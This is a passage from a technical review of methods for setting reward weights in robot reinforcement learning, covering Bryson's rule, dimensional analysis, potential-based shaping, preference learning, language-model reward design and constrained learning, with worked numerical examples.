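Overfitting also complicates comparisons between training methods. If engineers have tuned a reward for PPO over several years, as Munn and colleagues say of the IsaacLab tasks, a new algorithm may do badly on it for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's quality. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, call tuning weights by trial and error inherently flawed. The evidence from Booth and colleagues supports the weaker conclusion that trial and error can find weights that work in one set-up, but that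 an engineer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should expect to tune them again.

### Bryson's rule

Control engineers have a quicker way to get a first set of weights. Hespanha's textbook on linear systems offers Bryson's rule as a simple choice for the matrices Q and R in the quadratic cost. The engineer decides on the largest acceptable value of each quantity and sets

weight = 1 / (largest acceptable value)².

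Each squared term then equals 1 when its quantity reaches that value, whatever the unit.

Suppose an engineer will accept a speed error of 0.2 m/s and a torque of 20 N m at each joint. The rule gives weights of 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/20² = 0.0025, a ratio of 10,000. In the reward that Sabatini and colleagues use for Unitree quadrupeds, the tracking term is about 1.5 − 6e² when the speed error e is near zero, so the effective weight on squared speed error is 6. The torque weight is 0.0002, which makes the ratio 30,000. Relative to speed error, this reward therefore penalizes torque a third as much as the rule would. The published weights would match the rule if the engineer accepted about 35 N m per joint instead of 20.

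The comparison holds only for small errors. At an error of 0.5 m/s, the exponential tracking reward falls by 0.95, while the squared version would subtract 1.5.

It also depends on how the engineer counts the joints. The rule gives each joint its own weight, so if all twelve joints are at 20 N m, the torque terms add up to 12, while a speed error of 0.2 m/s adds 1. An engineer who wants total torque to count as much as speed would divide the torque weight by twelve, which raises the ratio to 120,000. By that standard, the published torque weight is four times too large instead of three times too small.

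The weights also don't keep a quantity within the limit used to set them. For example, if a robot's speed error e falls with torque τ according to e = 0.6 − 0.02τ, the error at 20 N m is exactly 0.2 m/s. Both quantities are then at their limits, and the total cost is 1 + 1 = 2. But the total is lowest at 24 N m, where the error is 0.12 m/s and the cost is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8. The best policy therefore exceeds the torque limit to make the error smaller than the engineer required. Engineers usually respond by adjusting the weights and trying again, so Bryson's rule mostly provides a better starting point for trial and error.

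### Normalising by range

An engineer who doesn't know which values are acceptable can use the largest values that are physically possible. Yang, Komura and Li (2018), in *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing when pushed. Their reward had six terms, each of the form exp(−α × error²): the tilt of the torso and of the pelvis, and the position and velocity of the centre of mass, both horizontally and vertically. They chose each α so that the term falls to 0.00001 at the largest possible error:

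α = 11.5 / (largest error)²,

where 11.5 is −ln(0.00001).

Yang and colleagues derived the largest errors from simple physics. For tilt, they assumed the body was lying horizontally. For the centre of mass, they treated the robot as a pendulum leaning at 45°, the angle at which its foot would start to slip if the coefficient of friction were 1. This gave largest errors of 0.768 m in horizontal position and 0.318 m in height, and so α values of 19.5 and 114.

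With this formula, every term loses half its value when the error reaches about a quarter of its range. If the weights are equal, a tilt of 22°, a horizontal displacement of 19 cm and a height error of 8 cm therefore reduce the reward by the same amount. Nobody chose that equivalence directly, and an engineer might well disagree with it. Yang and colleagues left five of the weights at 1 but set the weight on height to 5 to counteract gravity.

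The trained robot withstood forward pushes 19.5% stronger than the limit predicted by a standard simplified model, and backward pushes 11.5% stronger. It did so by tipping onto its toes or heels and locking its knees, as people do. Yang and colleagues argue that it is difficult to balance the influence of different quantities without this kind of physical reasoning. However, they report no comparison with a reward that lacks the normalisation, and they simulated the robot only in two dimensions.

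The physical range of torque can be a poor basis for its weight. If a motor can deliver 40 N m but overheats when it sustains 15 N m, dividing by the range gives squared torque a weight of 1/40² = 0.0006. Bryson's rule with the thermal limit gives 1/15² = 0.0044, about seven times as much.

### Weights with units

Dimensional analysis starts from the fact that quantities with different units cannot be added. Gulati and colleagues apply this to a robotic wheelchair. Their cost adds travel time to squared jerk, summed over the journey:

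J = T + w ∫ jerk² dt

(Jerk along the path and jerk across it have separate weights, but both weights start at the same value.) The integral is in m²/s⁵, so w must be in s⁶/m² for the second term to be a time. Converting the distance from metres to feet then also converts w, so the best journey stays the same.

To find a starting value, Gulati and colleagues consider a straight journey of length L that begins and ends at rest. For the smoothest such journey, the cost is

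J = T + 720wL² / T⁵.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best travel time, T = (3600wL²)^(1/6). The top speed, halfway along, is 1.875 × L/T. Requiring this to equal the highest permitted speed V gives

w = 0.0121 × L⁴ / V⁶.

For a journey of 5 m with a top speed of 1 m/s, w is 7.5 s⁶/m² and the trip takes 9.4 seconds. For 10 m, w should be sixteen times as large to keep the same top speed. With the old value, the wheelchair would reach 1.59 m/s on the longer journey, and the ride would feel much less comfortable.

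Gulati and colleagues multiply w by a unitless factor that the user chooses, because the formula does not determine how much comfort a passenger wants. In the straight-line case, doubling the factor makes the journey 12% longer and reduces the jerk by 29%. Only some people would accept that trade-off. Gulati and colleagues also impose the speed limit separately, because the weight alone does not guarantee that other journeys stay within it.

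Buckingham's theorem extends this reasoning to whole policies. If an equation relates n physical quantities whose units involve d independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, it can usually be rewritten with n − d quantities that have no units. Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, applied it to a motor that must swing a pendulum upright. The cost is

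J = ∫ (q²θ² + τ²) dt,

where θ is the angle from upright and τ is the motor torque. The weight q has the unit of torque.

The best policy depends on q, the motor's maximum torque and the pendulum. Girard divides every torque by mgl, the torque needed to hold a pendulum of mass m and length l horizontal. If two pendulums have the same values of q/mgl and maximum torque/mgl, their best policies are identical apart from scale. For example, a 1 kg pendulum 1 m long, with a q of 1 N m and a maximum torque of 5 N m, is equivalent to a 2 m pendulum of the same mass with a q of 2 N m and a maximum torque of 10 N m. Keeping q at 1 N m would make accuracy less important on the longer pendulum.

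The same scaling shows how far a walking robot's weights would have to move. Imagine a quadruped with every length doubled, made of the same materials. Its mass is 8 times as large and its torques, which scale with mgl, are 16 times as large. These are the corresponding changes to the Unitree reward:

| Quantity | Original robot | Robot of twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 1 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
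| Width of the tracking term | 0.25 (m/s)² | 0.5 (m/s)² |
| Weight on squared torque | 0.0002 | 0.00000078 |
| Weight on squared joint acceleration | 0.00000025 | 0.000001 |

With the original torque weight, a penalty of 0.24 on the small robot would become 61 on the large one, while the reward for forward tracking is at most 1.5. However, a larger robot is rarely an exact enlargement, and its motors may not deliver 16 times the torque.

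In *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) measured how well trained policies transfer between systems of different size. They rescaled each policy's sensor inputs and torque outputs, without retraining, and compared the result with an unchanged copy. They tested a simulated pendulum, a real one and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose mass and leg length they varied from half to twice the original. On exact scale models, the rescaled policy performed as well as on the original system. On other systems it was not necessarily optimal, but it generally did better than the unchanged copy.

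A rescaled policy also keeps the original's compromise between reward terms. If the small robot wastes torque, the large one wastes a proportional amount. Dimensional correctness still leaves a wide choice of weights. Girard solved the pendulum problem with q/mgl at 0.05, 0.1 and 10, which are all dimensionally correct, but the first two values penalize torque heavily and the third penalizes it lightly.

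Girard also found that when the weight q exceeds roughly ten times the maximum torque, the best policy is almost entirely bang-bang control. Raising or lowering q then has practically no effect unless it falls back near that level. An engineer making small adjustments in this range would see no change in the policy and might wrongly blame the training.

### Potential-based shaping

Some reward terms exist only to help the robot learn. For example, a term for standing upright gives a humanoid something to improve before it can run. Such a term also changes which policy is best. Potential-based shaping keeps the weights fixed, unlike a reward curriculum, and rewards the change in a quantity instead of its level.

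The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number that depends only on the state, and adds this to the reward at each step:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, because the potential of each state after the first is added in one step and subtracted in the next. Only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy, so F cannot change the ranking of policies, however large the potential is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. The argument requires that γ is the same in F as in the return, and that the potential is bounded. If an episode can end early, the potential must also count as zero after it ends, because otherwise the last term would not cancel.

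If a slumped robot has a potential of 0.2 and an upright one has a potential of 1, standing up gives an immediate reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.79. Each later step upright gives −0.01, and the discounted sum of those steps is −0.99, so the total is −0.2. Staying slumped gives −0.002 per step, which also comes to a discounted total of −0.2. Both choices give the same reward in the long run, but standing up gives an immediate signal that the training program can use.

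In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run. Their basic reward encouraged speed tracking and penalised falls, torque and changes in the motor command. With this reward alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. They then added three terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 m and symmetrical legs, either as ordinary reward terms or as potentials. Both versions corrected these problems.

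At well-tuned weights, the potentials helped only slightly. Training was slightly faster, and the basic reward was slightly higher and varied less between the ten runs. Theory suggests roughly this result, because a perfect critic would learn to subtract the potential from its predictions, which would leave every advantage unchanged. Potentials can therefore help only while the critic is still inaccurate.

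Ordinary terms and potentials differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one extra term at a time, from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. With ordinary terms, large weights made the robot earn much less of the basic reward. The term for an upright body did the most harm, because a running robot has to lean and sway. With potentials, the results changed far less over the whole range.

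This makes potentials easier to tune, but the comparison is not quite even. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount in F, so they set γ to 1 there while keeping 0.99 for the return. The terms then no longer cancel completely. For a robot that keeps running, what remains is

−Φ(s₀) + 0.01 × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …].

The part in brackets is an ordinary reward for a high potential, at one-hundredth of the weight. The potential for body height had a tuned weight of 1, so even at ten times that weight it affected the best policy only as much as an ordinary term with a weight of 0.1. By comparison, the ordinary height term had a tuned weight of 2. Much of the insensitivity may therefore come from the potentials' small effect on the final policy. Jeon and colleagues also scored every policy on the basic reward alone, so a policy that correctly responded to a heavier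 extra term would still get a lower score.

The robot's body height while running averaged 0.596 m with the ordinary term, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 m with the potential. If the target was only meant to help the robot learn, the second result is better, because the robot was free to find a more suitable height. But the potential would have failed if the engineer needed the robot to stay near the target height, for example to fit under a low ceiling.

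A preference for low torque is a real requirement of this kind, so a potential cannot express it. Suppose an engineer turned the Unitree torque penalty into a potential, counting the current torque as part of the state. When a robot goes from zero to 20 N m at all twelve joints, the potential changes from 0 to −0.96 and F is −0.95. If the robot then holds that torque, F is 0.0096 per step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is also 0.95, so running the motors hard forever brings no net penalty. Jeon and colleagues kept torque as an ordinary penalty in their basic reward, with a hand-tuned weight of 0.0001.

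## Can human judgements, automatic search or language models set the weights?

Bryson's rule, normalisation by range and dimensional analysis all leave an engineer to decide how much torque a small gain in accuracy is worth. Some researchers try to infer that trade-off from judgements that people find easier to make. Others let a computer try many weights, or ask a language model to revise them, and keep the weights that give the best final score.

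### The written reward as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward usually has particular test situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should use the written reward only as evidence of what the engineer wants, and should stay uncertain about anything those situations could not reveal. They assume that the engineer chooses a written reward with a probability proportional to

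exp(β × V).

V is the value, by the engineer's true standards, of the robot's behaviour in the test situations when it maximises the written reward. The constant β measures how competent the engineer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), points out that the possible true rewards need not be the ones the engineer could have written. They can therefore include a torque term even if the written reward has none.

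Suppose an engineer leaves heat out of the reward and tests the robot only on flat ground, where every gait generates equally little heat. The robot behaves the same way there whether or not the reward penalises heat, so the missing term is no evidence about whether the engineer cares about heat. On a steep hill, a cautious robot would allow for the possibility that heat matters.

Now suppose that the tests included the hill, where the robot can choose between a fast, hot gait and a slower, cool one. The engineer could have written a reward with a heat term, which produces the cool gait, or one without, which produces the hot gait. If the gait the engineer prefers is worth 1, the other is worth 0.5, and β is 5, then an engineer who doesn't care about heat omits the term with a probability of 92%, and one who does care omits it with a probability of 8%. If the robot initially assigns a probability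 of 50% to each attitude, the omission raises its probability that the engineer doesn't care about heat to 92%.

That conclusion is wrong if the engineer cared about heat but never measured it. Inverse reward design can therefore reduce neglect of a quantity that did not vary in the tests, but it reinforces existing neglect that the engineer did not notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes simple, independent errors, and leave systematic mistakes for later work.

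They tested the method in a simulated grid where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgot about lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. The robot sampled several possible rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw numbers describing each square. The advantage was less clear when the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

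Such caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. The method also takes a lot of computation for a learned controller, because the program must work out the best behaviour under each possible reward. For a walking robot, that would mean another training run each time.

### One reward per environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same reasoning to make weights easier to choose. An engineer tuning one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and spoils it in another. In this method, the engineer instead writes a separate reward for each environment. The program multiplies the likelihoods from these rewards to get a distribution over possible true rewards, and the robot plans with the average of that distribution.

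Two studies, with 30 people on a grid and 60 on a simulated robot arm, compared writing one reward per environment with writing a single reward for all of them. All participants were recruited online. In the arm study, they used sliders to set four weights governing the arm's distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible motion.

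In further experiments on the grid, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five present, it did about as well as writing a single reward, because the participant then had to weigh all five at once in each environment. The saving in time was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

This limits how much it can help when a policy neglects a physical quantity. A walking robot produces torque, acceleration and ground contact in every environment, so dividing up the environments does little to separate those terms. It might help more with foot clearance, which matters mainly where the robot could trip.

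The participants also had an easier job than an engineer. Ratner and colleagues showed them the motion that the true reward would produce and asked them to reproduce it. They didn't have to decide how close to a vase an arm should go, or notice that an important quantity was missing. A motion planner computed each new path, so participants could try a weight without training a policy.

### Comparing two motions

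People can often say which of two motions they prefer without being able to put numbers on the reasons. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to learn a reward in 2017, and according to Ratner and colleagues, Sadigh and colleagues chose the questions so that each answer would be informative. A common model gives the probability that a person prefers motion A to motion B as

1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)),

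where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two motions. A program adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible.

If people answer by watching videos, this can lead a policy to ignore a quantity they can't see. Suppose two gaits look identical, but one uses twice the torque. Viewers will choose each about half the time, and the formula gives 50% only when the two rewards are equal, so the best fit sets the torque weight to zero. The fit therefore treats torque as unimportant, rather than leaving its weight uncertain, even though the viewers had no way to judge it.

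A visible feature can also mislead viewers. On the Go2 that Ségas and colleagues tested, the policy that overheated the motors walked in a crouch. If viewers like a low, stable stance, and the reward has a torque term but no posture term, the torque weight fitted to their judgements could reward torque instead of penalizing it.

Displaying motor temperature and power beside each video would let viewers see what the video alone doesn't show. They would then have to decide, for example, whether walking 0.1 m/s faster justifies a motor that is 10 °C hotter, which they can't judge well without knowing what temperature damages the motor.

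The number of questions also grows with the number of terms. Fourteen terms have thirteen independent ratios between their weights. If each ratio could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, and the engineer wants to know each to within a factor of two, there are about 10¹³ combinations. Each answer at best halves the number of combinations that remain, so the engineer would need at least 44 questions, even if every question were perfectly chosen and every answer were correct.

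### Automatic search

A computer can take over the trial and error of setting the weights. It picks a set of weights, trains a policy with them, scores the finished policy, and uses the scores so far to pick the next set. An evolutionary search, for example, keeps the best weights and makes small random changes to them. This kind of search is called an *outer loop* because each step contains a complete training run.

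*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites evolutionary searches from 2010 to 2019 that adjusted numbers within a reward template people supplied. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) objects that automated reward design uses a lot of simulated experience and still requires someone to define success for each task.

The language-model search of Ma and colleagues allows for 400 candidate rewards per task. If each candidate had a training run as long as those of Sabatini and colleagues, the search would use about 40 years of simulated robot time.

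Luck also affects the result, because two training runs with the same reward can end with different scores. If 16 rewards are equally good and each gets one run, the best score will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the true mean. The winning reward therefore needs several fresh runs before anyone can trust its score.

A search over weights also cannot find a compromise that no weights produce, such as the balanced gait in the earlier three-gait example. Scoring gaits for balance would not help, because the search would produce that gait only if training fell short of the optimum. The program would have to change the form of the reward as well as its weights.

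### Language models that write rewards

A language model can rewrite the reward as code. The early system of Yu and colleagues could only adjust a fixed set of reward terms. One language model turned a request such as "stand up" into a description of the motion, and another chose the weights and target values for the terms. A planner then worked out the movements in real time, so the user could see the result and ask for a correction without waiting for a policy to train. The system succeeded on 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a language model that combined ready-made movements. It also controlled a real robot arm.

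Eureka searches more widely. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 rewards. Eureka trains a policy with each reward and scores it. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward, with the value of every reward term at several points during training, and prompts it for 16 revisions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task.

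Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Without the values of the separate terms, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, it did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on the tasks they selected. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

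All these scores measure task performance. On the 20 two-handed tasks, for example, the score is whether the robot succeeded. If an expert's reward also limits torque, the robot may succeed less often but move more gently, and in this comparison that trade would only lower the expert's score.

A reward that Ma and colleagues print as an example of successful editing shows what such a score can miss. A simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a penalty on the object's angular velocity ω. Above 0.5 rad/s, the printed code subtracts

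0.2 × exp(−5 × (ω − 0.5)).

This penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.2 just above the threshold to 0.001 at 1.5 rad/s, so it does almost nothing to discourage fast spinning. The mistake would not show in the term's average value either, because an average near zero could mean that the object is turning slowly or very fast.

A successor, *DrEureka* (2024), extended the idea to physical robots by having a language model design both the reward and the range of simulated physics. On real terrain, its quadruped walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with human choices for both, and it could balance on a yoga ball for minutes. The rewards included safety terms, but speed and distance are poor measures of heat or wear.

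### A system that changes only relative weights

*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in August, gives the language model much less freedom over the reward. It teaches robot arms tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and placing an object inside. GPT-5.5 first describes each stage as a list of geometric requirements, for example that the gripper lines up with the handle. A planner then tries to carry out the description in simulation, and a separate success check, fixed in advance, determines whether the task was done. GPT-5.5 repairs the description until it passes, after which it cannot change the requirements or their tolerances.

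Successful runs of the planner provide demonstrations for a first policy, and reinforcement learning adds limited corrections to it. Progress within a stage is

S = 1 − (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where each cost c measures how far the robot is from meeting a requirement and lies between 0 and 1. The language model can change the weights w, as well as the size of the corrections. Since the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only their ratios matter, and weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 2 and 4. If three terms have equal weights and the model doubles one, that term's share rises from a third to a half, and the others fall to a quarter each. Within a stage, more attention to one requirement always means less to the rest.

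The prompt for adjusting the weights includes a warning not to judge how close the robot is to meeting a requirement by its weighted reward alone. For example, a requirement that is 60% met and has a weight of 3 gives a weighted reward of 1.8, more than the 0.5 from a fully met requirement with a weight of 0.5. The prompt instead directs the model to consider how often each requirement was still unmet when the demonstration-trained policy got stuck.

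Keeping every cost between 0 and 1 did not prevent neglect. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on this reward without demonstrations, the policies never succeeded on any of the nine tasks. The robots often met the orientation requirements while moving away from the target position, and then stopped exploring.

The full system succeeded in 82.0% of simulated attempts, against 12.9% for Eureka with the same language model, and used 123 GPU-hours instead of 480. Demonstrations probably explain much of the difference in success, because Eureka had none and the planner that supplied them already succeeded 83.8% of the time. No experiment tested the same system with all the weights left at 1, so the benefit of adjusting them is unknown. Eureka's results also show that selecting on noisy scores can overstate success. On the task of pushing an emergency-stop button, its best success rate was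 61% during the search but 26% in the final evaluation.

On real Franka and Kinova arms, the success rate was 34.0% over 106 trials of six tasks. These arms ran camera-based policies that imitated the simulated controller, so the trials test the weights only indirectly.

The system's requirements cover positions, orientations and the gripper, so they cannot penalise torque, heat or jerk. The system measures effort in the arm's joints, but uses it to detect contact. The reward also penalises the size of the action, but the language model cannot change that penalty's weight, and the prompt ranks efficiency last among four priorities. Even so, the successful simulated motions were smoother than the planner's, with about a quarter of its typical variation in the action, although nothing in the system would have corrected jerky motions.

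### What the final score leaves out

An automatic search can neglect anything that its final score omits. If the score is success rate, and a hot gait succeeds slightly more often than a cool one, a better search will find the hot gait more reliably. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omission theorems apply to the final score as well as to the reward.

Ma and colleagues accepted that a fixed score may not match what people want, and tried replacing it with written feedback. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Most of 20 other people preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but visibly more stable, to the one from the original search. But both the feedback and the vote relied on watching the robot, so neither would have revealed an overheating motor.

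A better argument for automatic search is that the final score can include quantities that are hard to put into a reward. The program computes this score once per policy, so the score needs no discounting and does not have to guide individual actions. This suits quantities that change slowly, such as motor temperature. A search could run each trained policy for an hour in simulation and record the temperature of the hottest motor. It could then raise the torque weight until that temperature was acceptable. For noise or battery life, it could score the best few policies on the real robot.

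Someone must still think to include temperature, and must model or measure it. If the score adds speed and temperature together, someone must also choose their relative weight. That is easier than setting fourteen weights, because the score can leave out terms that exist only to help the robot learn, and an engineer can judge a temperature in degrees more easily than a coefficient on squared torque.

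## Can limits replace weights?

Engineers often know what value a quantity must not exceed, even if they can't say what one more unit of it is worth. A motor may shut down at 86 °C, or a battery may last a full shift only if the robot draws less than 100 W on average. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the engineer states each limit in physical units, and the training program calculates how heavily to weight the quantity.

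### From a limit to a multiplier

The constrained problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

J is the task return, Jᵢ is the expected amount of quantity i, such as average power, and dᵢ is its limit. A common method combines them in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(J₂(π) − d₂) − …

Each λᵢ is a *multiplier* and cannot be negative. The training program alternates between two steps. It first holds the multipliers fixed and trains the policy to raise L. The limits are constants here, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the multipliers as weights. It then holds the policy fixed and moves each multiplier in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λᵢ is −(Jᵢ − dᵢ), so the update is

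λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + step × (Jᵢ − dᵢ)).

Suppose a robot draws 140 W on average, the limit is 100 W, the multiplier is 0.002 per watt and the step is 0.00005. The new multiplier is

0.002 + 0.00005 × (140 − 100) = 0.004.

The next round of training penalises each watt twice as heavily. If the robot later draws 90 W, the multiplier falls by 0.0005.

A multiplier is an exchange rate between power and tracking reward, and training finds its value. Suppose this robot tracks its commanded speed best at 160 W, and saving s watts lowers tracking reward by 0.00005 × s² per step. With a multiplier λ, the best saving is λ/0.0001 watts, so power reaches the 100 W limit when the multiplier reaches 0.006. If the robot climbs a hill where each saving lowers tracking reward by twice as much, power would rise to 130 W under a fixed weight of 0.006. A policy trained for the hill with the limit would still draw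 100 W, because its multiplier would rise to 0.012. But it would lose twice as much tracking reward as on flat ground, which isn't worthwhile if the engineer's 100 W was only a rough preference.

If the limit is 170 W and the robot would draw 160 W without any power term, it already meets the limit. The multiplier falls to zero, and the robot still draws 160 W. By design, the policy ignores power until it reaches the limit. A limit therefore suits a shutdown temperature better than it suits wear, because less wear is always better.

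### When multipliers oscillate

The size of the step matters. The table continues the flat-ground example and assumes that the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier.

| Step | Power at the start (W) | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 140 | 120 | 110 | 105 |
| 0.00015 | 140 | 80 | 110 | 95 |
| 0.0002 | 140 | 60 | 140 | 60 |

The smallest step approaches the limit from above, the middle one overshoots but settles, and the largest never settles. Real policies also take time to adapt, so the multiplier may keep rising after it is high enough.

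A dented trade-off curve can cause oscillation even with small steps. In the earlier three-gait example, the balanced gait scores 0.45 for both speed and efficiency. If the engineer requires an efficiency of at least 0.4, the balanced gait is the fastest single gait that qualifies, but no multiplier makes it the best response. While the multiplier is below 1, the fast gait is best but violates the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once it passes 1, the efficient gait becomes best and exceeds the requirement, so the multiplier falls again. The policy keeps switching between these two gaits, and the engineer gets whichever one it is using when training stops.

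Experiments on robots have given conflicting results about how serious the problem is. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four constrained algorithms on BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the multiplier update, converged fast and stably with the lowest energy use. However, it failed to learn in *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to make a six-legged wheeled robot stand up. Changing multipliers keep changing the returns that the critic has to predict, so Ishihara and colleagues replaced PPO with an algorithm whose critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of one average. This version learned the task faster than one with an ordinary soft actor-critic.

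On BRUCE, a PPO policy with a conventional reward used about 2.3 times as much energy as the policy with an energy limit, which walked with straighter knees and lighter steps. A heavier energy weight might have achieved some of the same saving, so the ratio depends partly on how well Huang and colleagues tuned the conventional reward. They also had to search for the energy limit by trial and error, changing it in small increments, but the limit is in units that an engineer can interpret.

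### One framework for seven robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, an influential early demonstration on legged robots, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained policies for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The reward had only three terms, for tracking, torque and smooth actions. Eleven constraints covered everything else, including joint speed, unwanted contact, foot slip, foot clearance and gait.

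Instead of multipliers, Kim and colleagues added a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each constraint:

log(dᵢ − Jᵢ) / t.

The barrier falls towards minus infinity as Jᵢ approaches dᵢ. Its slope gives the quantity an effective weight of 1/(t × margin), where the margin is the distance to the limit. With the paper's setting of t = 100, the weight is 0.01 at a margin of 1 and rises to 1 at a margin of 0.01. The weight adjusts immediately, without a separate update that could overshoot. In principle, the barrier can also make a compromise in a dent score highest. With the efficiency requirement of 0.4, the barrier rules out the fast gait. The balanced gait scores 0.45 + log(0.05)/100 = 0.42, and the efficient gait scores just below zero.

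All seven simulated robots met their limits. Kim and colleagues also recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking on one real quadruped, Raibo. Its joint angles were outside their allowed range 0.7% of the time, joint speeds 0.1% and joint torques 0.2%. The limit for each was 2.5%.

Only one reward coefficient, the torque weight, had to change for each robot. It varied 30-fold, from 0.001 for Atlas to 0.03 for Mini-cheetah, even before correcting for mass. The torque limit only kept the motors within their specification, so how much torque the robot used below that limit still depended on a hand-tuned weight. Some limits, such as foot clearance and the range of Atlas's hips, also changed with the robot's size and shape.

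The constraints made it easier to move a reward from one robot to another. Kim and colleagues tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo and applied it to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C tracked its commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions. With constraints, it walked well, and the only change to the reward coefficients was the automatic correction for mass. But on Raibo itself, the constrained policy tracked less accurately than the conventional one until Kim and colleagues replaced its squared tracking penalty with an exponential term and raised the weights.

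They also tuned a simpler walking policy twice, once by adjusting weights and once with constraints. The robot initially bumped its body, slipped and ignored the desired trotting gait. Correcting this took nine rounds of changes to the weights but only three with constraints.

| | Speed reward | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.94 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| After nine rounds with weights | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
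| After three rounds with constraints | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The same team did both, and it changed each weight by a factor of 10 or 100 at a time, so a more careful search might have needed fewer rounds. When Kim and colleagues added the gait constraint, the robot's slip speed rose from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, just under the limit of 0.1 m/s. The policy used most of its remaining allowance once the gait constraint made slipping useful.

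How close a quantity gets to its limit depends on the method. Kim and colleagues compared their barrier with P3O, which penalises a quantity only while it exceeds the limit. Under P3O, average foot slip ended at its limit of 0.2 m/s, and several other quantities also ended at or near their limits. Under the barrier, average foot slip ended at 0.15 m/s.

### Averages that hide peaks

A limit on an average can still allow dangerous peaks. A joint that produces 5 N m for 95% of the time and 100 N m for the rest averages 9.75 N m. This satisfies a 10 N m limit on average torque, but the peaks could break a gear.

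An average can also hide differences between terrains. Suppose the robot from the power example spends half its time on flat ground and half on the hill, where saving power reduces the tracking reward twice as much. A single multiplier applies to both terrains and settles at 0.008, and the robot draws 80 W on the flat and 120 W on the hill. The average is 100 W, but a motor might overheat on a long climb.

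Kim and colleagues deal with peaks by limiting the share of time a quantity spends outside its allowed range. Each time step counts as 1 if the quantity is outside the range and 0 otherwise, so a small violation counts as much as a large one. Their torque constraint also averages over the joints. On a robot with twelve joints, one joint could exceed its torque limit 30% of the time without breaking the overall limit of 2.5%, if the other eleven never did. The measured violations were far smaller than that.

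Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, or Constraints as Terminations, respond to violations at each step and take their size into account. Whenever a quantity exceeds its limit, the training program treats the episode as ending with probability

δ = p × violation / largest recent violation,

where p is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

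Solo-12, a small quadruped, has a torque limit of 3 N m. If a joint produces 3.5 N m, the largest recent violation is 2 N m and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625. A robot with an expected return of 100 loses 6.25. Early in training, when the expected return is small, the same violation reduces it very little, so the robot can explore freely. Rewards must not be negative, or the robot could increase its return by ending the episode.

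The formula can still lead to neglect when several quantities exceed their limits at once, because the program uses only the largest δ. If torque gives a δ of 0.0625 and joint acceleration gives 0.05, reducing acceleration has no benefit until torque's δ falls below 0.05.

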